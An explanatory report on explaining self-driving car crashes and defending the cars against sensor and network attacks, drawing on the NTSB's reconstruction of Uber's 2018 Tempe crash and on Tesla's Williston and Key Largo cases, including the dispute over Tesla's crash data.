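# Explaining self-driving car crashes while keeping the cars resistant to attack

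## How a self-driving car decides, what it records and how it can be attacked

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software on board, performs the whole driving task. Driver assistance only steers, brakes or keeps distance for a human who must keep watching the road. After a crash, investigators can question the driver of a car with driver assistance, but a car with an ADS may have had nobody in it, and the reasons for its behaviour lie in its software and whatever data it saved.

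A post-incident explanation is an account of what caused the car to act as it did during an incident. Carmakers, regulators, insurers and injured people want these explanations for different purposes. They also want the car to have adversarial robustness, the ability to keep driving safely when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs, for instance by firing a laser at a sensor. Explaining incidents and resisting attacks use the same computers and memory, and the car has roughly a tenth of a second to make each decision.

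The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, uses an imaginary crash called the "Molly problem" to show why explanations matter. As Omeiza, Webb and colleagues retell it in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her. There are no eyewitnesses, so any information about the cause has to come from the car.

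### From a pedestrian to a brake command

Suppose Molly steps off the kerb some way ahead of the car. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light) each detect her. Perception software merges their readings into a single object with a position and the label "pedestrian", and a tracker links that object from one moment to the next to work out its speed and direction. Prediction software forecasts that she will be in the car's lane over the next few seconds. Planning software combines that forecast with the map, the traffic rules and the car's own position to produce a path and a speed, which in this case bring the car to a stop before it reaches her. Control software turns that plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

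*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", treats this modular layout as the standard one. The layout helps investigators because each stage passes the next a message an engineer can read. If the car hits Molly, perception may have failed to detect a pedestrian, prediction may have wrongly forecast that she would be back on the pavement, or the planner may have chosen too gentle a stop despite a correct forecast. But the stages affect one another, so an error may show up in a different stage from the one where it began. For example, a small error in the car's estimate of its own position can show up as bad steering.

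The alternative is a single learned model that goes from images to a path, or straight to steering and braking. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network…*, point out that such an end-to-end model can be trained directly for good driving rather than for intermediate targets that humans picked, and that sharing one network saves computation. Their own model also shows how this design makes an investigator's job harder. It takes one camera image and the car's speed and returns driving commands. A component that labels regions of the image works only during training, so on the road no message in the system corresponds to "pedestrian".

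### The time budget

The time budget is the longest the system may take from sensor reading to command if the car is to react safely. Every command rests on measurements that are already slightly old, and in the meantime the car has moved:

distance = speed × delay

A car moving at 29 m/s (about 104 km/h, or 65 mph) travels 29 × 0.1 = 2.9 m during a delay of 100 ms. If it must also wait 50 ms for another step, such as a check for false lidar points or a module that writes out an explanation, it travels another 1.45 m, or 4.35 m in all.

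Weng and Yun put the delay into the usual formula for stopping distance, v²/(2a) + vL, where v is speed, a the maximum deceleration and L the delay. If a is 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, braking from 29 m/s takes about 60 m. Increasing the delay from 100 ms to 150 ms adds only 1.45 m, but a car that would have stopped just short of Molly with the shorter delay now reaches her at √(2 × 7 × 1.45), about 4.5 m/s or 16 km/h. On a city street at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), the same extra 50 ms adds 0.67 m, and the car reaches her at about 11 km/h.

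Published time budgets vary with the design. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of running the driving software in remote data centres, allows 100 ms for control that must react at once and 300 ms for slower planning, the latter only if something on board can still respond within 100 ms. According to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026), Autoware, an open-source driving system, starts object detection and tracking on a 100 ms timer and control on a 30 ms timer. A timer can add delay, because if Molly appears just after one detection cycle has begun, the next is nearly 100 ms away. The learned driving model in *Beyond Planning* (2026) runs 20 times a second, which leaves 50 ms per cycle, and perception takes about 16 ms of that. An extra 20 ms of computation might fit in each cycle, but an extra 50 ms would have to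 run in parallel with the driving software.

Weng and Yun tested the effect of late decisions in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 12 runs for each configuration of their model. With delays up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 11 of 12 routes and collided on at most three. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the car finished one route at best and collided on ten or more. These results don't isolate the effect of delay, because in the runs at 100 ms and above they also lengthened the interval between decisions to match the delay. *Beyond Planning* shows how much that interval can matter. When its simulated car held each command until the next perception result, its driving collapsed at five perception updates a second. When a small extra module adjusted the commands between updates, taking under half a millisecond to run, the driving score barely changed. Driving can therefore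 fail abruptly when decisions are late or infrequent, but whether it does depends on the car's design.

Producing an explanation must not delay braking. A car can save data as it drives so that someone can write the explanation later, but a defence against false sensor data has to work before the car acts. If either runs alongside the driving software, it may compete for the same processors. Yano and Azumi describe running times that vary so much with the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running that designers cannot rule out an occasional missed deadline. When the software misses a deadline, the fallback is a minimal-risk maneuver. In Autoware, this is an emergency stop that relies on dead reckoning, with duplicates of the necessary software on a second computer.

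### Three kinds of record

A car may carry up to three records of a crash, which hold very different things.

| Record | What it holds | Time covered | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (EDR) | Speed, braking, throttle and similar vehicle data | Seconds around a crash | The owner, and others with permission or legal authority, using a retrieval tool |
| Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) | Whether the ADS was driving, takeover requests, faults, emergency manoeuvres; in newer rules, what it detected and commanded | Time-stamped events, plus a detailed series around a trigger | Authorised parties, in a standard format |
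| Engineering log | Sensor data, messages between software modules, internal variables | As long as the company chooses to keep | The company, and others mostly with its help |

The event data recorder (EDR) is the oldest and by far the most common recorder. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets what it records. The original rule required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second, so a car at 29 m/s travels 14.5 m between readings. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) confirms a move to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, phased in for most manufacturers between September 2028 and September 2031. The agency's research had found that 5 seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or where a car leaves the road.

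Even the longer record may not exist in Molly's case. An EDR typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, and hitting a pedestrian may not be, as Chen and Hynd (2025) note in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of technical advice to the British government. An EDR also doesn't record what the car's software identified her as. The DSSAD is meant to fill both gaps. It lists events that show whether the ADS was in control, and a collision or a fallback triggers more detailed recording. A draft regulation that the United Nations (2026) circulated in July would make such a recorder part of ADS approval. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, adds camera images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the trigger.

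People disagree a little about what the DSSAD is for. Chen and Hynd stress that it can show who was driving and therefore, in Britain, who is liable. According to a report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group that developed the requirements saw the DSSAD's main purpose as monitoring safety and identifying when the ADS was in control, with liability a permitted but secondary use.

The engineering log contains the most information of the three. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes one used for the Technical University of Munich's driverless race cars. Their software consists of 52 separate programs that exchange messages. The log puts those messages and the programs' internal values into a single file. The team can use this file for replay, which means running the driving software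 again on recorded or simulated inputs to reproduce an event.

Outsiders can seldom diagnose a crash on their own. In 2018, Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, complained that crash investigators had to rely on the carmaker and its technology supplier for the data and for help reading it (Levine, in *When AVs crash, limited data access can impede investigations*). He argued that without data from before and after the impact, it is almost impossible to distinguish between a sensor fault, a processing failure and a cyberattack.

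### What counts as an explanation

While the Munich team was testing its car on a track in Abu Dhabi, the software that reads the car's satellite receiver and motion sensors failed. The log contains a sequence of time-stamped states: position estimate invalid, controller invalid, no driving commands, emergency braking. It records what happened and in what order, but anyone explaining the incident has to infer which event caused which.

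According to the team's causal account, the car could not work out its position without motion data. The controller could not steer without a position, so it stopped sending commands, and a supervising program called for the brakes. That program should have reacted in one 20 ms cycle, but a programming error made it take two. The team also claimed that without the error, the brakes would have come on about 20 ms after the first failure. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Replay can test such claims, within limits. Molly walks the same path in a recording whatever the car does, so once the replayed car behaves differently from the real one, someone has to model how she would have responded.

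Some driving models produce a reasoning trace, which is text such as "slowing for a pedestrian" that appears before or alongside the chosen path. The trace may be correct, or it may just be text that usually goes with braking, when the model actually braked because of the lights of the car in front. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision, regardless of how plausible it sounds. The term also applies to an attribution map, which is a picture or list of how much each part of an input contributed to the output. One rough test of the trace is to erase the pedestrian from the images and run the model again; if the car slows exactly as before, the pedestrian was not the reason it slowed.

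### Who investigates in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates selected crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order a company to follow its recommendations. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes how this kind of investigation works. Investigators collect facts, arrange them into a chronology and work out a causal chain before naming contributing factors and a probable cause. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. Data from an ADS slow the work because there is more to collect and some of it is proprietary.

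NHTSA, a regulator within the Department of Transportation, writes vehicle safety standards, investigates possible defects and can order a manufacturer to recall cars. It is therefore less concerned with fully explaining a single crash than with finding out whether every other car with the same hardware or software carries the same danger. A partial explanation can be enough for this if it identifies something a recall can fix.

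### Three kinds of attack

Sensor spoofing interferes with the physical signal a sensor receives so that its readings are false. An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar, timed to look like reflections, to make it detect a nonexistent object or miss a real one. Forged radar waves and satellite signals similarly falsify the readings of other sensors. The attacker doesn't need access to the car's computers, but does need the right equipment and a workable angle to get a signal into the sensor, usually while the car is moving. Zhang and colleagues judge that it is still difficult to make modern lidars detect false objects closer than 5 m.

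Altering the scene is easier. A sticker on a sign, a projected image or an oddly shaped object by the road can make perception software mislabel something or miss it. The attacker only has to get there before the car does, though designing the alteration is easier with inside knowledge of the model. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect most attackers to lack that knowledge, because the models are proprietary. The alteration also has to keep working as the car approaches and its view changes.

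Network intrusion requires a way into the car's computers or the company's, such as a mobile data link, a server that sends updates, or the diagnostic port under the dashboard. An intruder may be on another continent and can attack commands or stored data directly instead of deceiving a sensor. Zhang and colleagues exclude network intrusion and end-to-end driving models from their survey, so their findings provide little evidence about either.

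Fooling one component is rarely enough, because a false reading matters only if it gets through sensor fusion, which merges data from several sensors, and then the later stages. Zhang and colleagues trace the effects of a phantom car created by lidar spoofing. To cause hard braking directly, the phantom must appear close ahead, where spoofing is hardest. A moving phantom farther away may work better. The tracker registers it as a real object, the prediction stage extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Attackers can also target the limited time the car has to process data. Some attacks in the survey aim to slow perception, and Yano and Azumi list the number of objects in view among the factors that lengthen running times.

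It is uncertain how often these attacks happen on real roads. Fernández Llorca and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers generally presume known failures of vision systems on the road are ordinary errors. They also wrote that conventional security holes seemed more common in practice than attacks on the AI. But the presumption of ordinary error depends on how good the records of those failures are.

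### Four possible conflicts

Recording, explaining and checking for attacks may all need the same processors. Sagmeister and colleagues warn that logging their whole software system uses a large share of the hardware and may disturb the driving. They also show that careful engineering can keep the timing of commands steady. On one test run, with processor cores reserved for the most critical programs and other measures in place, the interval between successive commands stayed within 0.57 ms of its target. Engineers would have to measure on a particular car whether a defence and an explanation method can share the remaining capacity.

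The industry has been most vocal about the conflict over storage. The new American rule requires an EDR to save about 200 pre-crash readings of each quantity it tracks, instead of 10, even if the crash cuts the car's power. Manufacturers and suppliers told NHTSA that this would require more memory, larger capacitors and perhaps new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that it would take a little extra memory and minimal software changes. Both sides were arguing about a few columns of numbers, whereas raw camera and lidar data, which an investigator would want in order to recognise a spoofed signal, take up far more memory.

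An attack can also corrupt the evidence. If an attacker uses a laser to make the software detect a car that isn't there, a recorder that saves only detected objects will record that false car. An explanation based on this record could accurately describe how the software made its decision but omit the attack. A network intruder might also change or delete the record itself.

The last conflict is over access, because investigators, owners and injured people need to read the data without depending on the company's goodwill, but others could also use any means of access they are given. A standards group of the engineering society IEEE told NHTSA that outsiders could use the diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data. It proposed encrypted keys that would lock the record to everyone except the owner and people with a legal right to it. Access to the software is a harder problem. Fernández Llorca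 and colleagues want independent auditors to have full access to the models, because only then can they test the models against the strongest attacker. But if those details leaked, a real attacker would have the same knowledge. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group was still planning a document to define "readily accessible" data.

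## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018: a decision reconstructed from internal logs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the car in the Molly problem, this one had an operator in the driver's seat. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

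The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an experimental ADS. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, reconstructs what the software did from when it first detected Herzberg until the car hit her. Investigators could do this because Uber gave them data from inside the ADS.

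### The last six seconds

The car was heading north at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right of two through lanes. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The timeline below follows the NTSB's reading of the log. "Other" was the system's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
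| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Lidar detects her as a new object, with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Label unchanged, so some history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left lane | Each new label removes the history |
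| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Label unchanged, so some history |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
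| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the ADS |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | | Operator brakes |

The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, every path it predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane.

### How a new label erased her motion

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal", the usual behaviour of that kind of object in that place. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane, and a bicycle could have the same goal. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report in the investigation's public docket.

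When the label changed, the software lost its record of Herzberg's movement across the road. A single position gives no direction of travel, so after most of the changes the software predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had some history to work with, but it combined this with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car.

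A rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements suggests that software could have used the lost positions to forecast the collision almost four seconds ahead, when the car was still 74 m away, by extending Herzberg's path in a straight line. She covered about 10 feet in the 1.7 seconds between her first detection and her entry into the left through lane. At that pace, nearly 6 feet (1.8 m) a second, she would need about 2.3 seconds to cross the 13.6-foot lane and would enter the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the impact. The log shows her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact.

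Even the correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from their observed speed and direction, and only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Yet Uber knew about jaywalking and trained its human operators to expect it. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

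### The one-second delay

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to.

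IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the system as alerting the operator at the start of this one-second delay, but according to the NTSB's final report, the alert came at the end. If the car could still avoid a collision within its braking limits at that point, the ADS would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard just to make the impact less severe.

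Judging by the logged speeds, the car had about 22 m left when the delay began. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², by the formula v²/(2a). That was more than the ADS allowed but slightly less than the 9 m/s² that Tempe police found the car could average on that road, although brakes also take a moment to build up force.

Even without the delay, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 mph or more, because the jerk limit meant the ADS needed over a second to reach its maximum braking. Uber later removed the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the same rough calculation gives an impact at a little over 20 mph. The software would have had to detect the danger earlier to avoid her altogether, and it might have done so if it had kept her past positions.

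### What an ordinary recorder would have shown

Volvo's own control modules also recorded the crash, each saving 8 to 15 seconds of data. Their data resembled an EDR's, covering the vehicle's motion but not what the ADS had detected. The NTSB compared the overlapping data and found that the two sources agreed. From such data alone, investigators could have established the car's speed and that the operator braked only after the impact. A conventional EDR with readings half a second apart could easily have missed her turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. One that saved data only when airbags deployed might have held nothing, because the airbags did not deploy.

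From the speed data alone, investigators could also have mistaken the car's slowing from 44.6 to 39 mph in the last two and a half seconds for a late reaction to Herzberg. The ADS log shows that 3.6 seconds before the impact, the software had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. Only the internal messages contained that plan, the labels, the predicted paths and the start of the delay. Uber's reason for the delay was in neither record, so investigators had to get it from the company.

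Investigators needed other evidence to establish what the operator was doing. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface, a tablet on the dashboard, and that neither of her phones was in use. The tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. Cabin video showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and records that police obtained from streaming companies showed a programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

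Video from the front of the car was a less reliable guide to what she could have seen. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* reports that Tempe's police chief cautiously speculated from the video that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided the crash. Four days after the crash, police re-created the scene at the same time of night. An officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing, standing with a bicycle, from 637 feet away. A police detective quoted in Phoenix New Times concluded that Herzberg would have been easy to see even without headlamps. The video was genuine, but it showed the road as much darker than it looked to people there.

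### How the NTSB used company engineers

The NTSB relied on the companies involved to obtain and interpret the data. The three-person group responsible for the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* included an Uber executive and a Volvo adviser. Uber supplied a summary of the events before the crash and later, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. The investigators used the sensor output to build their timeline. The same Uber executive was the only member from outside the agency in the group that examined Uber's operations, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

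This arrangement gave investigators access to people who knew what the software's labels meant. It also made them dependent on Uber for the most important evidence. Volvo's modules could confirm the car's speed, but no second recorder held the labels or predicted paths. Nothing in the NTSB's documents suggests that Uber altered the data, and much of it was damaging to the company. A less cooperative company could have made the investigation far harder, and access to company-held data became a dispute after later crashes involving Tesla and Cruise.

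The account of the braking system changed as the investigation went on. The trade publication Just Auto reported that, according to the preliminary findings, the system recognized 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. The findings also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, and that Uber said emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final report changed the time to 1.2 seconds, described an alert, and replaced the statement that emergency braking was off with more complicated rules for delaying and limiting it.

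### What the logs could not settle

The NTSB couldn't tell whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay. It also didn't fully explain the labels. In one passage of its final report, it attributes the system's failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it describes object identification as difficult for any ADS, and says that this one could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross there. Failing to classify her as a pedestrian and failing to predict that she would cross are different faults, which might need different repairs. The published timeline gives the label at each moment but not the features of the sensor data that produced it.

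The data also could not explain Herzberg's decision to cross. The NTSB considered that she might not have seen the car, or might have misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake. Toxicology tests found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment, but the agency concluded only that this might have affected her perception and judgement.

Uber tested whether its revised software would have avoided the crash by running a September 2018 version in simulation on the crash's sensor data. Uber reported that this version correctly labelled Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 m, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The simulation supports the claim that better software could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the new version contained several changes, including some unrelated to the faults that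 the NTSB described.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking shut off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally. In a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it, which provides some independent support for Volvo's results.

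### Why the software was only part of the cause

The automated driving system (ADS) reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. As far as the log shows, it worked as designed until the operator took the wheel. An account of the software alone would therefore identify design choices but not explain why Uber tested such a system on a public road with so few safeguards.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The agency attributed all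 three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

These findings came largely from staff interviews, company policies and video from the cabin. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Its cameras could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Uber had a technical system safety team, as the NTSB's operations report notes, but no separate operational safety division and no formal safety plan.

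*Death By Uber 4*, Green's critique of the investigation, objects to naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as a mere contributor. Green argues that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after so many uneventful trips. The NTSB's own analysis partly supports this, since it concludes that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But the agency also had evidence that she deliberately used her phone against company rules, which is more than a loss of vigilance. More detailed logs wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides accept that she was not watching and differ over how much responsibility belongs to the company that relied on her.

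The NTSB's six recommendations all concerned safety management and the oversight of testing, not a better recorder or a system that could explain its decisions. The one addressed to Uber, to finish building a safety management system, remained open until April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. By then another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

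### False alarms and provoked braking

In its documents, the NTSB treats false alarms as ordinary errors and never discusses attackers. Any lesson about adversarial robustness is therefore an inference from Uber's design, not a finding of the investigation.

Uber's one-second delay would have given the car some protection against an attacker who wanted to make it brake hard. An attacker using a laser to create a phantom object just ahead would have had to keep it there for the full second while aiming at a moving car. Needless hard braking is dangerous in traffic. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB doesn't report how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

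The one-second delay meant to prevent braking for false alarms also applied when the hazard was real. During that second, the car covered about 19 of the 22 m left between it and Herzberg. The delay was ten times the 100 ms within which a driving system typically has to react, so faster computers would not have made up for it. A less drastic design might have braked moderately while checking the hazard, which would have caused some unnecessary slowing but lowered the impact speed if the danger was real.

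Discarding an object's history created a different vulnerability. An attacker who could make the label of a real obstacle keep changing, perhaps by altering its appearance, might have made the software treat a moving object as stationary. In Tempe the software made this error without an attacker. Keeping the history could improve both safety in ordinary traffic and resistance to attack. It helps the software predict where a real pedestrian is going, and it could also help expose a phantom object that appears suddenly at close range or moves in an impossible way.

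The effect of leaving Volvo's emergency braking switched on, as Uber did after the crash, is less certain. A second system can brake when the first fails to, but an attacker may also be able to trigger it separately. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the delay and made its other changes, but the cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The result also covered only ordinary false alarms, not deliberate attempts to cause them.

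## Tesla in Key Largo and Cruise in San Francisco: crashes in which the company held the record

In May 2016, almost two years before the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model S ran underneath a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot, Tesla's name for its driver-assistance features that control speed and steering. The driver died without touching the brakes. The NTSB's report on the crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), criticises the federal rule on EDRs. The agency found that the 15 quantities in the rule were no longer enough to show who or what was controlling an automated vehicle in a crash. For example, a trace of the car's speed looks the same whether a person or a computer is controlling it.

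The Williston car had no EDR, because the rule sets standards for the device but doesn't require manufacturers to fit one. But it kept Tesla's own log, and Tesla gave the NTSB 53 variables from it, covering 42 hours. Investigators learned that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in all. They found no sign that the software had identified the truck.

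The log therefore contained the information missing from the EDR data, but only Tesla could read it. No commercial tool existed, so investigators relied on the company's software to retrieve and interpret the data. The NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer. It asked the Department of Transportation to define what data automated cars should record, and asked NHTSA to make sure that at least NTSB and NHTSA staff could readily get the data. After a later fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB said again that such recording requirements were needed.

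If the company has the only useful record, an investigation can fail because the car never saved the relevant fact, because the company doesn't produce what the car saved, or because the company produces it with a misleading account. The Williston crash mainly raised the question of what cars must save. The Key Largo crash led to a dispute over data that Tesla had but did not produce. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise faced penalties for what it left out when it described a good recording.

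### Key Largo, 25 April 2019

George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, towards a T-junction. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and had raised the speed to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

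Autopilot is driver assistance, not an ADS, so McGee was responsible for watching the road. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. The two sides disputed whether Tesla shared the blame, which depended partly on what the car had detected. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts they agreed on shortly before trial. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not warn him of them or apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert, without giving a cause.

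### The missing snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs sensor video and data from the driving software into a single file that Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla's engineers can turn this file into an "augmented video", which shows what the software was detecting and planning from moment to moment. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla stores these files. The car sends the snapshot to Tesla, whose system indexes it by the Autopilot computer's identification number. The system then unpacks the file and distributes its contents across servers, indexing them by a second identifier, which is assigned to the trip.

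McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. In their Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe this as standard practice for Teslas. Marking a file for deletion frees its space, but the contents usually survive until the computer overwrites them.

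About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, at a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. The technician focused on the unit that runs the touchscreen and told Riso that the data were corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, said that switching the computer on could have started a software update and put the file at risk.

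Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It found no snapshot under either identifier, concluded that the car had never sent one, and held to that for more than a year. The plaintiffs were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot.

In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the highway patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that he would do the same if he wanted to destroy the evidence. He worked instead from a forensic copy of the computer's memory. Thadani and Siddiqui report that within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot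 on the night of the crash.

Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along. The plaintiffs accused it of deliberate concealment and asked Judge Beth Bloom either to enter judgment against the company or to declare Autopilot defective without a trial on that point. She refused both. She found Tesla negligent but did not find enough evidence that it had meant to withhold or destroy anything. She also noted that the plaintiffs now had all the data, with three months left before trial. Tesla had to pay their costs for recovering and analysing the snapshot.

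Some of the evidence fits poorly with a failed search. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from an Autopilot team manager that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's central database. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, conceded that the company had been "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Even on his account, the plaintiffs could not check Tesla's answer against its servers, because only Tesla could search them. They disproved it only because a second copy happened to survive in the wrecked car.

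In a different Florida case, a state judge did find wilful misconduct. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders from 2023 to produce test records. Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages of them only in July 2025. Electrek later attributed an October 2025 finding of "willful" violations to the Key Largo case, but it appears to have confused the two cases.

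### One recording, two explanations

Before the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot, the forward camera video showed what was in front of the car, but not how the software had interpreted it. In the augmented video that greentheonly built, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 m) away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 m) away. The car also plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe.

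At 62 mph, the car needed about 55 m to stop if it braked hard, at 7 m/s². If it had braked that hard as soon as it detected the Tahoe, it would have hit it at roughly 15 mph, or 20 mph if it had braked 100 ms later. The plaintiffs also argued that other log data, which Tesla produced late, showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 m), almost twice the distance the car needed to stop.

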